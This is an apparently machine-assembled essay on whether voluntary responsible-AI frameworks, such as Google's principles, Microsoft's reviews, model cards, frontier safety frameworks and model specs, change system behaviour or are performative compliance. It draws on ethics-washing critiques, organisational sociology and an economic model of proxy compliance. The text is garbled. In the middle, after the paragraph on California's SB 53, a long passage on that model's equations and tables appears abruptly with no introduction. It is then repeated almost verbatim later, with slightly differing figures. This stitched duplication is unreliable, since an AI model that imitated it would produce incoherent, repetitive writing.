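# Responsible AI frameworks as performative compliance: the critiques and the evidence on whether they change system behaviour

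## What responsible-AI frameworks are and what they are meant to change

A responsible-AI framework is a set of principles, procedures or pledges by which an organisation says it will keep its AI systems safe, fair or accountable. Some writers use the term very broadly. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) counts the European Union's AI Act as a framework, alongside academic proposals and the principles that single companies publish. The dispute over whether frameworks do any good mostly concerns voluntary ones, which a company has no legal duty to adopt and can revise when it chooses. Google, Microsoft and other large developers have been publishing such frameworks since 2018. Critics say much of this activity is for show, and whether they are right depends on what the documents contain and how they could change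 the way software behaves.

### Six kinds of framework

Ethical principles are the most general kind of responsible-AI framework. Google announced seven of them in 2018 and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". One was that the company would "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender or income. A principle this general states a goal, and someone else has to work out how to meet it when building a product to a deadline.

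Internal reviews and checklists are meant to assign that work. At Microsoft, a team that wants to release a generative AI feature answers a short set of factual questions, and an automated system then directs the team to the requirements for the feature's level of risk. Microsoft requires a second review for what it calls sensitive uses, where staff can foresee a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a significant physical or psychological injury, or a restriction of human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. The number of launches that reviewers altered or stopped would be more useful than these totals for judging whether the reviews change systems.

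The best-known form of documentation is the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model, proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The developer states what the model is for, which uses fall outside its scope, how it was tested and how well it did. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results broken down by group (age, sex or skin type, for example) and by combinations of groups, because a good average can conceal poor results for some groups. Their examples included commercial face-recognition systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem discovered only after the systems were in use. Filling in a card doesn't change the model itself, but cards were meant to help buyers compare models and avoid those unsuited to their purpose, and to help developers notice where their errors fell.

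Companies make joint public pledges, usually at a government's invitation. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven American firms promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limitations. In May 2024, sixteen organisations from several countries went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risk below those thresholds.

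The documents promised at Seoul belong to a fifth kind, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models to required safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, before the summit, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

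A safeguard is a measure that makes such an ability harder to steal or misuse. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Others restrict what users can get from the model, for example by filtering requests and answers. METR quotes OpenAI as committing to hold back a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At a further threshold, "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development. So a frontier safety framework has an if-then form that a general principle lacks, and at least on paper it bears directly on the decision to release a model.

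The sixth kind, the model specification, is a developer's written statement of how its model, rather than its staff, should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an order of authority for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on the model, and users, with some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution, and says in *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the text primarily for the model, Claude, and that the text plays a crucial role in training. By contrast, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the main audience, meaning the company's employees as well as users and policymakers.

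Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents specify. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a revision of the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in a new situation.

### From a written rule to an outcome in the world

For any of these documents to matter, its text must lead people in the company to follow a procedure, and that procedure must turn up information that changes a decision to train or release a system. The company must then ship a different system, ship it later, or not ship it at all, and people outside the company must be better off as a result. A model specification takes a shorter route because its text can be used in training, which can change the system's properties without anyone making a decision about its release.

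Take an invented company that sells software for ranking job applicants, and give it the rule "test for bias before release".

A framework's text can require testing for bias without specifying which groups the test should cover, what measure it should use, or how large a gap counts as a failure. If the company never sets a pass mark, it can comply by running any test and getting any result.

Even if the engineers fill these gaps sensibly, they still need time, data and someone whose job it is to carry out the procedure. A team under pressure may rerun an old test on data from another product and tick the box, so the form records a procedure that the team didn't actually follow.

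Now suppose the test is a real one, and it shows that the software shortlists 30% of Black women and 50% of equally qualified white women. With the release meeting a week away and customers already signed, the head of product approves the launch and has a line about the gap added to the model card's section for caveats. The company has completed every step and reported the result honestly, and an outsider reading the card would see a company that follows its own rules. But the software is exactly what it would have been without the rule.

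If the head of product instead postpones the launch and the engineers retrain the software until the gap closes, the rule has changed how the system behaves. How much it has changed depends on the test data. Software that treats the engineers' sample of applications evenly may still mark down people with career breaks, or applicants for a type of job that the sample did not include.

Even fair software may not change hiring. Employers can ignore its ranking or use it for posts it was never built for. Customers who dislike the delay from testing can buy from a rival that ran no test. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue more generally that an AI company's decision to withhold a system does not necessarily improve matters if another company provides one instead. They compare this to selling a fossil-fuel asset, which transfers the climate risk to the new owner.

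Even if every link holds, the rule may have made no difference, because the engineers might have run the test anyway, out of professional habit or fear of a lawsuit.

### The charge of performative compliance

Performative compliance means visibly following a rule without achieving the change in outcomes the rule was meant to produce. Critics say responsible-AI frameworks are largely performative in this sense. They argue that the reviews, cards and pledges win trust and may help keep regulators away, while the systems and release decisions stay much as they would have been without them. This criticism can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

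They may mean that the firm is insincere. The invented company announces its bias rule because customers have been asking, and its managers never intend to let a test hold up a sale. This is usually called ethics washing, the use of ethical language or procedures to gain trust or avoid regulation while practice stays the same. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), a paper on trust in AI, warns that organisations can use principles to claim ethical legitimacy without meaningfully changing their practices or who holds power. That possibility is hard to dispute, but showing that a particular company has done this takes evidence of what its managers intended, which outsiders seldom see.

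A second possibility is that everyone means well but the procedure changes nothing. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports a workshop in which practitioners placed regulatory requirements on a grid of impact against effort. They rated requirements that help users, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, as high-impact, along with requirements that help developers, such as logging. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management, which they saw as serving mainly auditors and regulators, as low-impact despite the considerable work involved. The paper concludes that staff give superficial treatment to rules that seem to exist for somebody else's inspection. That is plausible, but the grid recorded participants' opinions of the requirements, not how they carried them out. The requirements were also regulatory, and staff might follow a voluntary rule more carefully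 because they chose it, or less carefully because nobody will check.

The last version is the least obvious, because the procedure does work, only on the wrong thing. Suppose the invented company tests its software by sex and by race, and has 400 equally qualified applicants to test it on:

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 |
| White women | 100 | 50 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 |
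| Black women | 100 | 30 |

The software shortlists 80 of the 200 men and 80 of the 200 women. It also shortlists 80 of the 200 white applicants and 80 of the 200 Black applicants. Both tests show equality, yet a Black woman's chances are well below those of a white woman or a Black man. Mitchell and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure, a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But it had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory.

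*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect results like this. When enforcement depends on evidence that an inspector can verify, and producing that evidence costs less than reducing the harm, firms will produce the evidence. The paper calls this proxy compliance, which can happen without bad faith.

The distinction affects which remedies would work. Press exposure might shame an insincere firm into running its tests. But if staff already run the tests diligently and are testing for the wrong things, exposure would do little to help and could well lead the firm to run more of the same tests.

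### Who writes, revises and enforces a voluntary framework

The company mostly does all three. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook behind its reviews. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote, though OpenAI credits public feedback with many of its changes. Governments can bring companies together and suggest what to promise, as they did in Washington and for Seoul.

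Companies that write their own frameworks can also revise them. In a filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure scheme, Microsoft says its Office of Responsible AI defines which uses of AI the company restricts and periodically updates the definitions. Google's 2018 principles listed four kinds of application the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google dropped the list in February 2025. The list was arguably the part of the principles that outsiders could most easily have checked. Google's *Our AI Principles* now has three headings, "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress".

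Companies may revise their frameworks in good faith. A safeguard designed for the models of 2023 may suit those of 2026 badly, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach so long as they gave public reasons. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve frameworks and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that when a company publishes no record of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has adapted its safeguards to new models or weakened them.

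Enforcement is the weakest of the three. At Microsoft, a council of senior executives led by its president and its chief technology officer holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the staff who run the programme also report to a board committee. Many firms describe less structure than this, but everyone in it answers to the company that profits from the release. Across the twelve frontier frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that most developers qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The joint pledges are no firmer. The companies at the White House accepted some third-party oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology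 or hold the companies to account.

Frontier safety frameworks are no longer voluntary everywhere. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Developers also choose most of the wording, so those worried about fines have some reason to promise less.

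The vendor makes its system exactly as auditable as the floor requires. It can't sell a system that falls below the floor, and exceeding the floor would cost more, win no extra customers, and make it easier for a regulator to collect evidence against the vendor. The customer does monitor a little less when the system is easier to audit, but not by enough to offset this added exposure.

Mitigation takes more work. Its cost is kₑe²/2, so each further unit of mitigation e costs the vendor kₑe. Each further unit also saves λF × (H + Δ) in expected penalties. The vendor stops where the cost equals the saving, or earlier if there is no harm left to prevent:

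e = min{ θ, (λF / kₑ) × (H + Δ) }

H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm) / (1 + βm)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Mitigation: how far the vendor lowers the probability of harm | Result |
| θ | Probability of harm with no mitigation | 0.6 |
| λF | Size of the penalty that depends on evidence | 1 |
| kₑ | How steeply the cost of mitigation rises | 1 |
| t̄ | The required floor for auditability | 0.2 |
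| m | How much the customer monitors | Result |
| α, β | How strongly auditability and monitoring raise the chance of evidence | 1, 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from independent audit | 0 or 1 |
| H | Exposure to penalties through ordinary evidence, allowing for the customer's reaction | Result |

H is slightly larger than the chance of evidence, 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm), because mitigation helps the vendor both by making harm less likely and by giving the customer less reason to monitor, which makes evidence scarcer.

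In this example, the best amount of mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes the harm entirely. Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as meeting the floor exactly while doing less mitigation than is best for society. With their example values, the customer's monitoring satisfies m = (0.6 − e) / (1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m). Solving this together with the mitigation equation gives the following results.

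| Setting | Switching cost s | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

For the first row, substituting m = 0.03 into the formula for H gives 1 − e^(−0.23)/1.03 ≈ 1 − 0.795/1.03 ≈ 0.23. Easier switching cuts expected harm by about 27%. In the last row, H + Δ is at least 1.18, above the 0.6 needed, so the vendor prevents all the harm and the customer has nothing left to monitor.

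## The argument that frameworks are for show, a formal version of it, and the replies

Decades before any company published AI principles, sociologists studying schools, hospitals and personnel departments described rules that exist mainly for display. They explained how such rules can arise without anyone lying. Critics of responsible-AI frameworks make a similar case, and in 2026 two researchers turned part of it into a mathematical model.

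### Rules as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and written procedures because the society around them considers these structures proper. They wanted to explain why formal structures kept growing even though researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and got round inspections. The usual theory, that organisations have these structures because they coordinate complicated work efficiently, did not account for this. A "No Smoking" sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. A company's econometric forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them.

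Such rules tend to get in the way of the work because they are too general to fit each case. An organisation loses support if it drops them, but becomes less efficient if it follows them to the letter. It can avoid both problems by keeping the formal structure while letting staff work as circumstances require, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals become vague, and data on results are no longer visible. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". Because inspection would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work, Meyer and Rowan predicted that these organisations would try to minimise inspection. They also wrote that trustees, accreditors and government agencies often prefer to avoid inspecting them.

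Meyer and Rowan expected this more of organisations whose output is hard to evaluate. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker has to produce cars that work, whereas it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate someone. AI products seem to be easy to evaluate in some respects and hard in others. A buyer can find out fairly quickly whether a coding assistant writes working code, but not whether hiring software is fair to every group of applicants, or whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen. If Meyer and Rowan are right, ceremony should be more common around fairness and safety than around performance. However, their paper is purely theoretical. It sets out six propositions and suggests how others might test them.

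The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the idea to rules set by a legislature. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But according to the podcast notes in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Act never clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what it meant and how to measure compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers responded. She argued that a law invites symbolic responses if it is vague, regulates procedure more than results, and is weakly enforced. Employers create an equal-opportunity office or a written policy, which shows that they are trying. According to the same notes, responses that succeeded in showing effort became the accepted ones and spread to other organisations.

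Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger took the argument further in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Employers had set up internal grievance procedures, which personnel specialists promoted as protection against lawsuits. Courts then began to count these procedures in employers' favour, so employers had helped to shape the standard by which judges assessed them. Symbolic compliance can therefore occur under binding law as well as voluntary rules. The same could happen under an AI law such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

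Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals and universities, where an auditor cannot easily observe the quality of the work. The auditor therefore checks whether the organisation has a system for checking itself. The organisation arranges its work to leave records that an auditor can follow, and a clean report reassures people who still know little about how well it treats patients or teaches students. Power thought this could go wrong if staff kept the audit well away from their real work, or if the audit took the work over and they did whatever produced good records.

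Critics wanted a better account of how these effects come about. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) asked what mechanism makes them persist and change, and answered with a later model in which the audit trail itself shapes the organisation. Critics of AI frameworks should be asked the same question, because calling a model card a ritual doesn't explain what keeps the ritual going when everyone involved would prefer a safer product.

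Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell gave part of an answer in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), which distinguished two kinds of decoupling. The term usually means a gap between policy and practice, as when engineers at the invented hiring company skip the bias test and record it as done. The other kind is a gap between means and ends, as when the engineers run the test as required, for sex and race separately, and miss the unequal treatment of Black women. Bromley and Powell argued that pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what their policies say, and that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential problem. They expected this gap to make internal structures more complex, keep organisations in constant reform, and draw resources away from core goals.

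Evidence of faithful compliance therefore answers only half of the charge. Closing one gap may also widen the other. For example, a regulator who wants to be sure that every company runs the bias test will specify it exactly, and an exact test will suit some products badly.

Neither gap proves deceit. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes arose without anyone planning it. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers, too, often promote practices without expecting organisations to take them very seriously.

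### How AI writers applied the argument

Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) starts from the premise that governments and companies turn to ethics when they are unable or unwilling to make law. Ethics then looks like an easy alternative to law. A company can choose among many frameworks and take the commitments it likes, and even fundamental rights begin to look optional, though they are not. Wagner proposed keeping ethics but setting minimum conditions for it, including outside participation, independent oversight, a stable list of standards, and a clear statement of how the ethical commitments relate to existing law. Few frameworks that companies have written for themselves would meet all of these conditions.

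The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members, only a handful of them ethicists. In a 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he recalled being assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, members from industry objected to the phrase and the group dropped it, so the published guidelines spoke only of critical concerns. He argued that the companies the guidelines would constrain were represented in the group and softened the text. He called the result ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best then available anywhere. His account is better evidence of intent than outsiders usually have, but it comes from one participant.

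In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines and noted that companies can generally break them without penalty. Roughly 80% of the guidelines included accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers can devise technical fixes. They gave much less space to wider social and environmental harms. A company can therefore work on the problems it already knows how to handle, and point to that work when someone proposes a law. Hagendorff concluded that in practice ethics often serves as marketing.

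Brent Mittelstadt's argument in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Mittelstadt compared AI principles with the similar principles of medical ethics and asked why the medical ones have some force. Doctors share the aim of restoring the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of care. Their profession has a long history of turning principles into practice, and a doctor who ignores them can lose the right to work. Each of these is weaker or missing in AI development. An engineer who sincerely accepts that software should be fair therefore has little help in deciding what this requires, and does not answer to a professional body if the software is unfair. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on principles may hide deep disagreement about what they mean.

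For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people whose job is to handle ethics inside technology companies. They found that these "ethics owners" work within assumptions common in the industry: that talented engineers can sort out ethical questions for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can do. Under those assumptions, companies turn ethics into checklists and metrics that fit the way they already work. They warn that showing how seriously a company takes ethics can become more important than changing the product.

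Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, gives a practical example of the same kind of failure. An ethics team wants a panel of ordinary people to advise on a product's risks. Everyone approves of the idea, but very little happens, because the risk team cannot settle how to recruit and pay the panel or protect trade secrets, and the product team has never run one. Schiff also points out that superficial compliance hurts conscientious companies by making it harder for them to stand out.

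These writers describe several plausible ways that frameworks could end up being for show, and they give good reasons to distrust a framework that nobody outside the company can check. But none of them measured how AI systems behaved with and without a framework. Hagendorff's sample shows what guidelines contain, and the interviews in *Owning Ethics* show what ethics staff find difficult.

### When declarations weaken one another

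By 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues had counted 84 documents setting out principles for AI. Governments then added declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration in 2026. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, published that year, Floridi argued that this abundance does harm and compared it to monetary inflation. If a central bank issues more currency while output stays the same, each note buys less. Similarly, if institutions issue more norms without more enforcement, each norm has less influence on what people do.

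Floridi thinks the alarms about AI are true, unlike those in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, and that people stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on them. Attention fades when every summit is called historic, and distrust of one institution spreads to others. Companies' incentives don't change, since signing a declaration requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad.

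The argument does not condemn all non-binding rules, which lawyers call soft law. Floridi distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding data-protection guidelines preceded the European Union's data-protection regulation, for instance, and influenced its content. To recognise an iterative text in advance, a reader can check for:

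- a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- an explicit link to a coming binding instrument, with a timetable;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- some duty to monitor or report.

On this account, a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, but a text with all of them may still lead to nothing if political will collapses. Floridi judges the four summit declarations and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to be mostly substitutive. The OECD's AI principles are a partial exception, because they have a peer-review process behind them and the legislative history of the EU's AI Act refers to them.

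Floridi argues that substitutive rules also do harm of their own. They use up the time of campaigners who sit on advisory panels, and they let politicians answer demands for a law by saying work is under way. The public may believe that someone is overseeing AI when nobody is. One of Floridi's examples is Robodebt, an unlawful automated system for recovering welfare payments in Australia, which Floridi describes as having formally adopted AI ethics principles. But Robodebt was running by 2016, and Australia published its national AI principles in November 2019, the month the government began to abandon the scheme's method. Those principles can hardly have given false comfort while the scheme did most of its damage.

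The wider argument also rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Floridi cites research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, but does not count declarations and compare them with what companies or legislatures did next. The text is also ambiguous about frontier safety frameworks. Floridi first lists "responsible-scaling commitments" among the private rules vulnerable to inflation, because companies adopt them voluntarily and assess their own compliance, but later describes responsible-scaling policies as working differently, with the consequence built into the mechanism. These descriptions can both be right only if the company carries out the consequence when a model crosses a threshold.

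### A model of proxy compliance

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (July 2026), Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson work out how much harm a company would prevent if it cared only about sales, costs and penalties. A vendor, which could be the hiring-software company, sells an AI system to a customer, which could be an employer. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the system, meaning how easily others can check it, and how much mitigation to do. Mitigation directly lowers the probability of harm.
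2. The customer sees both choices and buys if auditability reaches a required floor, such as a procurement rule. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor the system.
3. Harm either occurs or does not. A regulator can impose a penalty only if there is usable evidence, which becomes more likely with greater auditability and closer monitoring.

Monitoring costs the customer money, and it pays only if the evidence helps the customer recover some of the loss. A customer who would have to rebuild software and retrain staff to change supplier can't threaten to leave as convincingly, and so recovers less. The model represents this by dividing the recoverable share of the loss by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching, so locked-in customers monitor less.

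The vendor makes its system exactly as auditable as the floor requires, because it can't sell a system that falls short. Going above the floor would cost more, win no extra customers, and make it easier for a regulator to collect evidence against the vendor. The customer monitors a little less when the system is easier to audit, but not by enough to cancel the vendor's added exposure.

Mitigation takes more work. Its cost is kₑe²/2, so each further unit of mitigation e costs the vendor kₑe. Each further unit also saves λF × (H + Δ) in expected penalties. The vendor stops where the cost equals the saving, or earlier if there is no harm left to prevent:

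e = min{ θ, (λF / kₑ) × (H + Δ) }

H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm) / (1 + βm)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Mitigation: how far the vendor lowers the probability of harm | Result |
| θ | Probability of harm with no mitigation | 0.6 |
| λF | Size of the penalty that depends on evidence | 1 |
| kₑ | How steeply the cost of mitigation rises | 1 |
| t̄ | The required floor for auditability | 0.2 |
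| m | How much the customer monitors | Result |
| α, β | How strongly auditability and monitoring raise the chance of evidence | 1, 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from independent audit | 0 or 1 |
| H | Exposure to penalties through ordinary evidence, allowing for the customer's reaction | Result |

H is a little larger than the chance of evidence, 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm), because mitigation benefits the vendor both by making harm less likely and by giving the customer less reason to monitor, which makes evidence scarcer.

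In this example, the best amount of mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes all the harm. Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as meeting the floor exactly while mitigating less than the best amount for society. With their example values, the customer's monitoring satisfies m = (0.6 − e) / (1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m). Solving this together with the mitigation equation gives the following results.

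| Setting | Switching cost s | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The first row can be checked by putting m = 0.03 into the formula for H. The exponential of −0.23 is about 0.795, dividing by 1.03 gives about 0.77, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.23. Easier switching cuts expected harm by about 27%. In the last row, H + Δ is 1.18, well above 0.6, so the vendor prevents all the harm and the customer has nothing left to monitor.

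The last row of the table combines both reforms, but in this example the audit alone removes the harm. An audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough, however locked in the customer is. Easier switching can't do this alone, since setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations raises mitigation only to about 0.39. This agrees with the paper's view that lock-in makes proxy compliance worse but that the problem can arise without much lock-in.

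In the model, the floor of 0.2 produces mitigation of 0.18 even when the customer is completely locked in and does no monitoring, because even modest auditability creates some risk of a penalty. Raising the floor to 0.5 would increase mitigation to 0.39. A documentation rule can therefore reduce harm if the documents make the system easier to check and a regulator can act on what they reveal. For a voluntary framework with no penalty behind it, λF is zero, so mitigation in this equation is also zero, however good the documents are.

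Burnat and Davidson add two other reforms to the same equation. If companies have to report incidents, and the reports reach a regulator in a usable form, vendors face extra penalties and do more mitigation. Liability for the harm itself has the same effect, and it doesn't depend on evidence that the vendor controls. Burnat and Davidson warn that outside audits can become ceremonial too, in which case they add little to Δ.

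Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real market, so the 27% does not measure the actual benefit of easier switching. The model has one vendor and one round of play, and everyone knows the risk at the start. Its result about auditability depends heavily on the assumption that customers buy at the floor and place no value on anything above it. If some employers paid more for software that outsiders could test thoroughly, a vendor might go beyond the floor.

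A bigger limitation is that the vendor in the model responds only to the benefit of adoption, its costs and expected penalties. It has no reputation to protect over time and no staff who would mind causing harm, yet advocates expect voluntary frameworks to work partly through reputation and staff. The model shows that a firm like this can rationally combine visible compliance with weak mitigation, but it can't show that AI companies are like this.

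### Replies to the critique

Elettra Bietti objected in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that some critics had begun to treat ethics itself as the fraud. She uses "ethics bashing" to mean reducing moral philosophy to corporate ethics boards and codes and then dismissing all of it. She accepts that companies use ethical language as a façade. But that complaint is a moral one, and a critic who says a company failed people needs some account of what it owed them. Law can't supply all of that account, because laws can be unjust or fail to cover a new product. This is a good reply to people who think that ethics is useless and only regulation matters. It doesn't defend any particular company's framework, and Bietti did not mean it to.

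Defenders of frameworks can find more direct support in the sociology. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They thought that people who commit to a ceremonial structure also commit to "making things work out backstage", and that the resulting good faith is not fraudulent. Edelman also allowed that the staff of an equal-opportunity office might push for real change, even if the employer had created the office for show.

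Some evidence of this comes from American workplaces. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Employers who made particular people responsible, through committees, dedicated staff and affirmative-action plans, saw the broadest increases, and their other programmes worked better too. This suggests that formal structures can matter, some much more than others. The result may not carry over to AI, since those employers were subject to anti-discrimination law and an outsider could count how many managers came from each group.

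The model can accommodate this reply. Suppose that people inside the vendor count harm to others at three-tenths of its full social cost. Adding 0.3 to the expected penalties raises mitigation in the locked-in example from 0.23 to about 0.50, without a change in the law or a new auditor. A framework might have this kind of effect if it gave an engineer who wants to delay a launch a written rule to point to, or a manager whose job depends on enforcing it. The size of the effect in a real company is an empirical question.

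Another defence is that voluntary rules can serve as a draft for legislation. Floridi, who sat on the EU's expert group with Metzinger, points out that the AI Act drew on the group's work, which included the guidelines Metzinger called ethics washing in 2019. The Act bans social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger had seen the group drop, though it excludes military uses and so does not cover autonomous weapons. Metzinger may well have been right about what the industry members wanted, but the guidelines still contributed to a binding law. The motives behind a framework therefore don't determine its eventual effect.

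Frontier safety frameworks have moved in the same direction, since California now legally requires a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily. The company pledges at Seoul, unlike the governments' own statement, also gave specific tasks to sixteen named organisations, which is one of Floridi's signs of iterative soft law. But when companies write the first version voluntarily, they choose much of the wording, as employers did with grievance procedures, and legislators might have acted sooner without it. Floridi doubts that voluntary rules can become law in this way internationally, because European data protection had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, and global AI governance mostly lacks them.

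The critique also has a logical weakness, because a determined critic can make it fit any evidence. If the hiring company has no framework, the critic can call it negligent. If it has one and ignores it, its practice doesn't match its policy. If it follows the framework and the software is still biased, the framework doesn't achieve its purpose. If it delays the launch and fixes the software, the delay was good publicity, or fear of a lawsuit would have produced it anyway. Any of these explanations could be true of a particular company, but a critic who is ready to use all of them is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against. Defenders can do the same by saying that every bad outcome would have been worse without the framework.

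Some critics do make claims that evidence could refute. Floridi says that the inflation argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. Burnat and Davidson predict, among other things, that giving outsiders independent access should narrow the gap between the results a vendor reports and those outsiders measure.

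## What would count as evidence that a framework changes behaviour

Suppose the invented hiring company adopts its bias rule in January, and by December the gap between the shortlisting rates of Black and white women has halved. The company credits the rule, but the gap might have narrowed anyway. Checking the claim requires estimating the counterfactual, which is how the gap would have changed without the rule.

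### What would have happened anyway

Researchers cannot observe how an organisation that adopted a framework would have behaved without it, so they often estimate this from organisations that did not adopt one. This works badly when adoption is voluntary, because companies that take safety seriously are more likely to write a framework. Any difference between adopters and other companies may only reflect how careful the adopters already were.

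Researchers who study pollution have faced this problem for decades. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* gives three reasons a profit-seeking firm might cut pollution when no law requires it: to save money, to satisfy customers or investors, or to head off regulation and lawsuits. AI developers have similar reasons to add safeguards. For example, a chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell. Asking firms about their motives doesn't settle the matter, because a firm that hopes to avoid regulation wants officials to believe that it has done a great deal and that the market will keep it doing so without a law.

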